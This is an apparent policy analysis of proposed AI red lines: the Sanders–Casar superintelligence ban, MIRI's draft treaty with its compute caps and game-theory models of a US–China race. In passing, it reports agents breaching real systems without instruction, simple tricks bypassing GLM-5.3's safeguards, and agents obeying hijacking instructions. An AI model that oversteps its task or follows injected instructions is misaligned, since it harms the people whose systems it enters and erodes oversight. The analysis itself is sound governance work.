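On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

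With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans, and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet it. The summary also covers AI that could disempower humanity, which is closer to what the signatories of the Statement fear.

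The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but at first it would bind only the United States. MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The researchers therefore want Washington and Beijing to start the pause together and bring in all other countries.

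### The draft agreement and its thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft agreement of 15 articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. A 2026 conference version presents the draft as one way to implement the Statement's prohibition.

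Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence or to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. Article II defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Articles II, IV and V set these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
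|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Permitted training that uses more than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Allowed only in a registered, monitored facility |

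Sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. An American and a Chinese inspector must both agree in writing before training starts. To get their approval, a developer must show them its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. The new technical agency that runs the system may allow exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The main cap would bar companies from training another model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, over ten times the limit. People could keep using GPT-4 and every other existing model.

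### Why the draft caps compute

A limit on capability would target the danger more directly, but developers can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late. They can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that compute tracks capability only roughly, since better data or algorithms can make a smaller run produce the better model. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need. MIRI calls its threshold of 10^24 FLOP a "gamble" that this is too little compute to build superintelligence, and defends the low figure by comparing AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

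A simple formula connects the limit on training with the limit on chips:

**time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)**

Chips run below their top speed in practice because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the fraction of top speed they achieve. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

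Scher and colleagues assume a less precise kind of arithmetic, which lets an H100 perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and 50% utilisation. Each chip then does about 10^15 useful operations per second, which gives these times:

| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | 10^23 FLOP (cap for existing models) | 10^24 FLOP (cap for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
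| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours |

The top row shows why the limit is 16 chips. Training a forbidden new model on an unregistered cluster of that size would take two years, and anyone who tried might well get caught. The limit does less to prevent further training of existing models, because the same cluster could reach the cap on such training in ten weeks and continue past it. This gap matters because reinforcement learning has greatly improved some models without any change to their first stage of training. Halving the permitted cluster would only extend the ten weeks to about five months.

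### Gathering the chips

Under Article V, each country has 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, register it and place it in a monitored facility. Large data centres can stay where they are. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a shared site, but they keep ownership and can use the chips remotely. Anyone who wants to move registered chips must give 14 days' notice and get approval.

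The deadline looks unrealistic given the proposal's own timetable. Governments would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but they would have two years to find the smallest clusters. The delay may not matter much at first, because most of the world's AI chips are in a few large facilities.

Articles VI and VII extend control to chip factories and how chips are used. Companies could still sell access to existing models, but operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The two governments could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile them, leave the agreement and quickly get ahead in AI development.

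### Who would be in charge

Article III gives power to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Both must agree to every decision, and either can veto the technical agency. The agency's head can tighten or loosen the thresholds in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other countries can suggest amendments but cannot vote on them.

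This arrangement reflects where advanced AI development takes place, and it would allow quick decisions when the two governments agree. It would work badly if one of them cheated. Short-notice inspections need the council's consent, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the same rule, either could block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect each country to rely on its own intelligence services as well, but a government that found evidence of cheating would have no neutral body to take it to.

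Article XII of the draft treaty would allow any party with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, and the council reviews each action but does not have to approve it beforehand. Between two nuclear powers, the clause could turn a dispute over a data centre into a war. The authors reply that states may use force against such a threat whatever a treaty says, and that explicit rules would deter violators and help prevent abuse.

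### Countries that stay out

The draft offers other countries that join the chance to buy AI chips and use them under supervision. Requests from non-members will normally be refused. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries unless the coalition decided to stop that too. A country that tried to build superintelligence on its own would face sanctions and, as a last resort, the same attacks as a member that cheated.

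The use of force against outsiders is legally the weakest part of the draft. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that never signed it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter provides for self-defence after an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Leaving the treaty is hardly easier than staying out of it, because a member must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

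Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States.

### Getting there in stages

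The authors do not expect anyone to adopt the whole draft at once. They sketch one possible path in six stages:

1. The two leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries begin tracking chips.
2. Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs.
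3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The agreement comes into force.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and the balance of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence with those safeguards in place.

The US–China incident channel resembles a small part of the second stage. The principles the two countries have announced do not include the cyber pledge from the first stage. The early stages would be useful even if no ban followed, because advance notice of a large training run could prevent a false alarm. MIRI thinks a crisis or a near miss might produce the political will for the remaining stages.

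### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues are unusually frank about the drawbacks of a ban. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The United States would also give up its technological lead. American companies could keep their existing models but could not use them as a base for much better ones.

China would make a sacrifice too, though the paper discusses it less. Article VIII restricts research into better AI chips and ways of making them, and sales of chipmaking equipment would need American consent. After spending years trying to catch up in chips, China would be agreeing to stay behind. The two concessions might balance, although each government would probably see its own as larger.

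Secrets would also leak, because inspectors from a rival country would read a company's training code and the technical agency would have to pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing. The draft forbids inspectors to take data out of a training facility, but a skilled engineer can still remember useful ideas. Military data centres would get less intrusive checks, which would protect secrets but give less confidence that nobody is cheating there.

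The authors also admit that a government could misuse central control of AI chips and records of what researchers do. They answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. That is a serious reply, but it compares a possible future danger with powers that governments would acquire immediately. The safeguards they suggest, such as narrow legal authority and transparency, would have to be in the first version of any treaty.

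### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

The most serious technical objection is that a fixed cap becomes weaker every year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply the amount of compute by this efficiency gain and call the result "effective compute". If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows as much capability after *t* years as a cap of 10^24 × *r*^*t* would have allowed at the start.

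Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar estimate of 3.5-fold. But a month after the draft appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the recent decline was between 16-fold and 60-fold per year. The analysis tracked how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach various scores on an index of AI benchmarks fell between 2023 and 2025.

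| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the cap is worth after one year | After two years | Time until it is worth 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

The higher rates are uncertain. Estimates for individual scores ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. A critic commenting on the full post suspected that two inefficiently trained models had produced the result. The median stayed at 16 without them, and the critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200.

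Progress under a ban would probably be slower than this. Small models improve quickly partly because they are distilled from larger ones, and a ban would end the supply of new larger models. Some algorithms also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes research that attributes most of the measured progress in the first stage of training to a few such algorithms. A low cap might therefore stay effective for longer than average rates of progress suggest.

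To keep the cap effective as efficiency improves, Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin, let the technical agency reduce it, and restrict the research that would erode it. Reducing the cap works only for a while, because the permitted size of an unregistered cluster has to shrink with it. If efficiency triples every year, that size falls from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years; if efficiency improves 16-fold every year, it takes one year. After that, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible, so the cap depends on the restrictions on research.

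### Research limits and free speech

Article VIII covers research on ways to make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, or to train them across scattered computers. Some of this research could continue under supervision, and the technical agency would ban the rest. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the prohibited research, so a professor could break the law by giving a lecture or posting a proof.

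Requiring AI research to be kept secret would raise a free-speech problem in the United States under the First Amendment. The proposal's main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a rule is constitutional. Secrecy would be harder to justify for AI research than for bomb design, because much AI research is already public and has many peaceful uses.

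Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary, because AI capability grows through both compute and algorithms, and limiting one would still allow progress through the other. They also think it is enforceable. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. Most researchers would obey the law, they argue, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

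That estimate is out of date because it counts only people. In 2025 the authors judged that existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. By September 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development tasks, under human supervision. The draft lets people keep running existing models, so a small group could use one to do banned research on permitted chips. The authors warned that this problem would require a later agreement to include more invasive controls on how people use AI, but a version written today would need those controls from the start.

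### When would the ban end?

The Statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. The draft is only slightly more specific. It suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had succeeded for years and experts agreed its methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence.

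Critics can reasonably ask how researchers would build up such a record while the ban kept them from training the systems they most needed to understand. Researchers could still study existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but methods that work on those models might fail on much more capable ones. The authors answer that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the work goes well. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but fear it would be too short. They also reject using early human-level AI to solve the problem quickly, since people would first have to know they could trust it.

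Uncertainty about when the ban should end is a good reason not to set a date in advance, but without one the decision is left to two rival governments. The agreement has no expiry date, and both must agree to relax it. A country that expected to lose the race could therefore keep the ban in place for its own advantage, even after most scientists thought it safe to proceed. If the ban instead expired every few years unless both renewed it, the country that expected to win could end it by refusing to renew.

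## Help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the release of open models

Two proposed red lines deal with models that can help people attack others. Unlike the systems a superintelligence ban would cover, these models already exist. One red line would forbid developers from releasing a model that gives material help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The other would forbid them from releasing a model that enables major cyberattacks. Both are meant to guard against attacks by third parties, such as terrorists or criminal gangs, but it is the developer who breaks the rule by releasing the model.

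"Material" help is hard to define. A chemistry textbook gives a poisoner some help, so the question is how much a model adds to what people can already do, and that changes over time. If a rule compared each new model with the ones anyone can already download, a single breach would compromise it. Once one company released a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack, other companies could release equally capable models because these would add almost nothing. A fixed list of tasks that no released model may be able to perform would avoid this, but it would also make companies withhold models when criminals already had something just as good.

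### Claude Mythos

The subject became a higher priority on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. The Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, usually to break into a computer.

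Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but that none of the organisations was Chinese. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

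On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in mid-July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

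After Mythos made an abstract danger concrete, banks hurried to repair their networks and the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have the power to block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks in cybersecurity or biological weapons.

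### Why rivals might agree

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Both governments have good reasons to want this, since an engineered virus would cross borders and Chinese banks run some of the same software as American ones. Neither government can threaten to retaliate against a gang it cannot identify, as it could against another government.

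Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that each country should reduce such risks for its own security, whatever the other does. The two could still exchange methods, such as ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens. Sheehan admits that explaining how to test for a dangerous skill can come close to explaining how to build it. He proposes sharing only what helps safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

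Beijing also shows some signs of worry. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed cyber and biological threats from non-state actors before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Bessent said afterwards that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". He thought an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped to change their minds. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, so it deserves some caution.

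Bessent's aim also conflicts with how Chinese companies release their models. Almost all are open-weight, and no one can stop criminals from getting a model that anyone can download.

### Models that nobody can recall

The June order worked because Anthropic controlled access to Fable and could switch it off. No government could have shut off GLM-5.3 this way, because it is an open-weight model. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) launched it in August.

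GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview and was nearly as good at building exploits. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3.

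Other testers also found GLM-5.3 dangerous, though less advanced than the best American models. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-step attacks. It completed three at least once and never refused. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, and the government put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index to estimate a longer lag. In July, AISI put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

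If American companies withhold a dangerous model, this lag gives its first users perhaps four to seven months to repair the flaws it finds before anyone can download an equivalent. Hospitals and power companies often take longer than that to update old equipment.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of building exploits. Two weeks is far too short to repair much software, but the delay shows that at least one Chinese developer accepts the principle of testing before release. A longer delay could be a reasonable rule for cyber capabilities, especially since defenders can use open models too.

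Delaying the release of a model's weights would do much less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Companies can distribute a software fix in days, but vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage and the worst outcomes may be much worse. For biology, a lasting ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models makes more sense than a waiting period.

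### How dangerous are Chinese models?

The most detailed public survey is Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a June report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It covers seven leading Chinese developers and draws on public benchmarks, the developers' own documents, threat reports and known uses of the models. Remler asks what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital is dangerous even if an American model is more capable.

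On cyberattacks, Remler found that Chinese models could help with individual stages but needed human guidance for complex exploits. He expected them to manage without that guidance sometime in 2026, and GLM-5.3 seems to have done so within months. DeepSeek's R1 model refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as two comparable American models. He also cites a CAISI finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions when attackers tried to hijack them. This mainly endangers the people using the agents, and a red line on helping criminals would not address it.

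The evidence on biological risk is worrying but indirect. R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions in a test of practical virology, while human experts averaged 22.6%. Remler found no Chinese technical paper that mentioned testing for biological risks, although several of the companies had signed international commitments on them. Safeguards also varied between model versions. On one set of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98% to 6%, and that of ByteDance's from 96% to 7%. The rates recovered only after the drop had appeared in public benchmarks.

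Growing and spreading a virus takes equipment, materials and practice as well as knowledge, so a model's good score on virology questions does not show that a novice could do it with the model's help. The most rigorous studies of AI's help with biological weapons have left out Chinese models, and Remler accepts that the link between these capabilities and actual misuse is unclear. His findings strongly support testing Chinese models properly, but they do not establish that any has crossed a red line on biology.

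None of Remler's six recommendations is for an agreement with China. The first would have the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) took 22 days. Faster assessments would help American buyers, but even an assessment within 72 hours would come too late to stop misuse of an open-weight model, because thousands of people may have copied it by then. A red line on release would need a test before the model is published, which only the developer or its own government can require.

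### The House chairmen's report

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on 20 November. The committees found that companies across the American economy were using the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on one of Moonshot's.

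The chairmen warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite a series of cyberattacks on South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that criminals use open models, though it does not show that the attacks would have failed without one.

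Their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Those bans might reduce American dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws, but they would not stop criminals from using GLM-5.3. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the report vague about the specific risks to companies that use the models. He thinks the bigger danger is that American developers cannot match Chinese prices, which can be as low as a thirtieth of theirs.

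Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the chairmen also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. A successful programme could produce an American model as useful to criminals as GLM-5.3, so a red line on misuse has to depend on what a model can do, whichever country it comes from.

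### Safety or containment?

MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States should not use the AI talks to press China to restrict open models. Chinese companies release their models openly so that people at home and abroad will build on them, and Beijing would see such pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. The pressure would also contradict American policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration praised open models for their "geostrategic value", and the United States does not restrict its own. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September 2026.

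Bessent's remarks have made the suspicion more plausible. In May he said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that the country would put "US best practices, US values" into AI models and then roll them out to the world. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to write the rules for a market in which it was losing customers.

The objection is convincing against asking China to give up open release altogether, but weaker against a narrow rule under which both countries test models before release and withhold the weights of the few that fail. Chinese companies could still publish nearly all their models. The rule would restrict them more, because American companies already keep their best models closed, but Washington would have to accept the same limit on the open models it wants to promote.

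Beijing may even find such a rule easier to enforce than Washington would. Chinese developers must already register models offered to the public and pass a security assessment, though the system grew out of controls on political content. In the interview Brown reports, Bessent said that American reviews are voluntary, although the administration reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory ignores safety concerns.

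### An attack on a power grid

Suppose criminals download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to black out a city for ransom. Under the proposed red line, the developer would have broken the rule by publishing the weights, and its government would have broken its promise by allowing it. Neither government wants criminals to have that ability, so both could accept the rule without giving up anything they value.

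If a military intelligence service caused the same blackout with a model it had never released, the rule on release would not apply. Only a ban on states' own AI-enabled cyber operations would cover this attack, and such a ban is not plausible at present. Both countries have cyber forces and conduct most of their operations in secret. Investigators often struggle to prove who carried out an attack, let alone whether AI wrote the code. As AI writes more of all software, the ban would also come to cover nearly all hacking, including the spying that neither government intends to stop.

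The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes the US–China dialogue can define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase of talks cannot achieve this, and they are probably right about a general ban. A promise not to attack civilian power grids in peacetime, with or without AI, is more realistic, but it might not achieve much. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The promise would also not cover preparations for an attack. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in the networks of energy companies and other infrastructure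 to be ready for a conflict, an accusation Beijing denies.

A state could also let criminals act for it. If it secretly gave a gang a powerful model, that would count as equipping criminals under a well-written rule, as would publishing the weights. But if the gang had downloaded an open model, the state could say that it had supplied nothing, and investigators who identified the model would still not know who was behind the attack. This gives Beijing its own reason to limit the release of the most dangerous models. If someone used a Chinese model to black out an American city, Washington might wrongly blame China, and Chinese officials would have to use the new incident channel to persuade the Americans otherwise before they retaliated.

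## Arguments for and against limits that bind both states

The case for a binding agreement between the United States and China rests on five premises:

1. Some AI failures would harm both countries.
2. Competition keeps either country from stopping alone.
3. Both would rather hold back together than race each other.
4. Negotiators can define the line clearly enough.
5. Each side can catch the other cheating in time to respond.

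If all five claims are true, an agreement would serve both countries even if they remained rivals. Critics dispute each one, and who is right often depends on the red line.

### Would a failure harm both countries?

An AI system that copied itself across the internet would cross borders as easily as an engineered virus. Smaller accidents have already affected bystanders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports Australia's claim that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. The reaction to a failure could also do harm. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University, that governments may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

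Sceptics reply that the worst harm is hypothetical. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) answers that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as was the case with viruses before modern medicine. That is true, but it shows only that the danger is possible. The agents that broke into real systems last summer are better evidence of the danger, because nobody had told them to attack those targets.

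Some red lines need a different justification, because an autonomous weapon that works as intended mainly harms the enemy, and mass surveillance mainly harms a government's own citizens. The case for a deal on weapons would have to rest on fear of accidental escalation or of the weapons spreading to others.

### Could one country stop alone?

The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* describes competitive pressure on both companies and governments. A company that delays a model may lose customers and investors to rivals, and a government that restrains its companies fears losing power to another state.

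Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two states are really racing. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has also let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. If they are right, the United States could slow down without giving up much, and describing the situation as a race might start one.

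Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a road map towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This is some evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence, though one company's ambition is not state policy. An agreement between the two states is probably necessary for long pauses but not for short ones. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks without any agreement, but on most estimates a delay of a year would use up the whole American lead.

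### Two small games

Whether both countries would rather hold back together depends partly on what each could gain by cheating. Suppose each government decides whether to restrain its AI developers or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the payoff to the government making the choice. The numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

| Choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
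|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in the first game, 5 in the second | 2 |

In the first game, racing alone yields 3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint, so neither government wants to cheat. But each fears restraining alone and getting nothing. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, so a government should restrain if it thinks *p* is at least 2/3. Two governments that each put *p* at 60% will race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

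Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each side needs less trust in the other when a mutual race looks more dangerous. If the payoff from a mutual race were only 1, a probability of 1/2 that the other side would show restraint would be enough.

In the second game, a government that races alone gets 5. Each government now does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because a government that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by cheating.

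A high enough chance of getting caught can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose the rival catches a cheater early with probability *d* and goes back to racing, so that both get 2. If a cheater who isn't caught gets 5 from racing alone, the expected payoff from cheating is 2*d* + 5(1 − *d*), or 5 − 3*d*. That is no better than the 4 from honest restraint if *d* is at least 1/3. A larger payoff from racing alone would require a higher chance of detection. If it were 10, *d* would have to be at least 3/4.

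States also have to detect cheating early. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, notes that the threat of future punishment can deter rivals from cheating when they deal with each other repeatedly. But the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most work, might end with the first success. A rival that discovered the cheating after that would have no later round in which to punish it.

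### Which game do people think they are in?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control deal would be unstable because "breakout" was too easy and the prize too great. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb and keep it as a deterrent, whereas those who fear AI think building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

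*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and disputes Ash's figure. Suppose a country that races alone has a probability *q* of losing control of its AI, and otherwise wins. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the loss from catastrophe, and zero the value of both sides holding back. If the rival holds back, racing is better than holding back only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, or equivalently if *q* is less than *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

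This is a strong reply to Ash, but it depends on how leaders value the outcomes. One reader of the essay pointed out that a ruler who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see victory as the difference between dying and living almost for ever. Such a ruler would accept a much higher risk.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence by starting from the racers' own assumption that it could defeat a nuclear-armed state. A technology that powerful would be just as deadly to its maker if it escaped control, and rivals would have good reason to attack before anyone finished it. It would also let the few people in charge of it overthrow their own democracy. This argument works well against a race for a decisive weapon, but it is much weaker against competition for better software, medicines and drones, where countries can gain a great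 deal without anyone winning outright.

Abraham and colleagues give a formula for the point where one game becomes the other. The first country to build AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either has cut corners on safety. Two equally careful countries each have a 50% chance of coming first. If one hurries, the careful one's chance falls to *x*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when:

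**(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c***

The left side is what a country expects to gain by hurrying while its rival is careful. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. Both countries have a reason to stay careful only if the expected harm from hurrying is greater than this gain.

The formula assumes that both governments see the same risks, and they may not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump in Shenzhen calling superintelligence, his government's word for AI in general, "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". If he believes that, he is likely to think the gains from winning outweigh the danger. Xi speaks more often of keeping AI under human control, but that does not show how much risk he would accept to win.

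### Why the country behind may be harder to persuade

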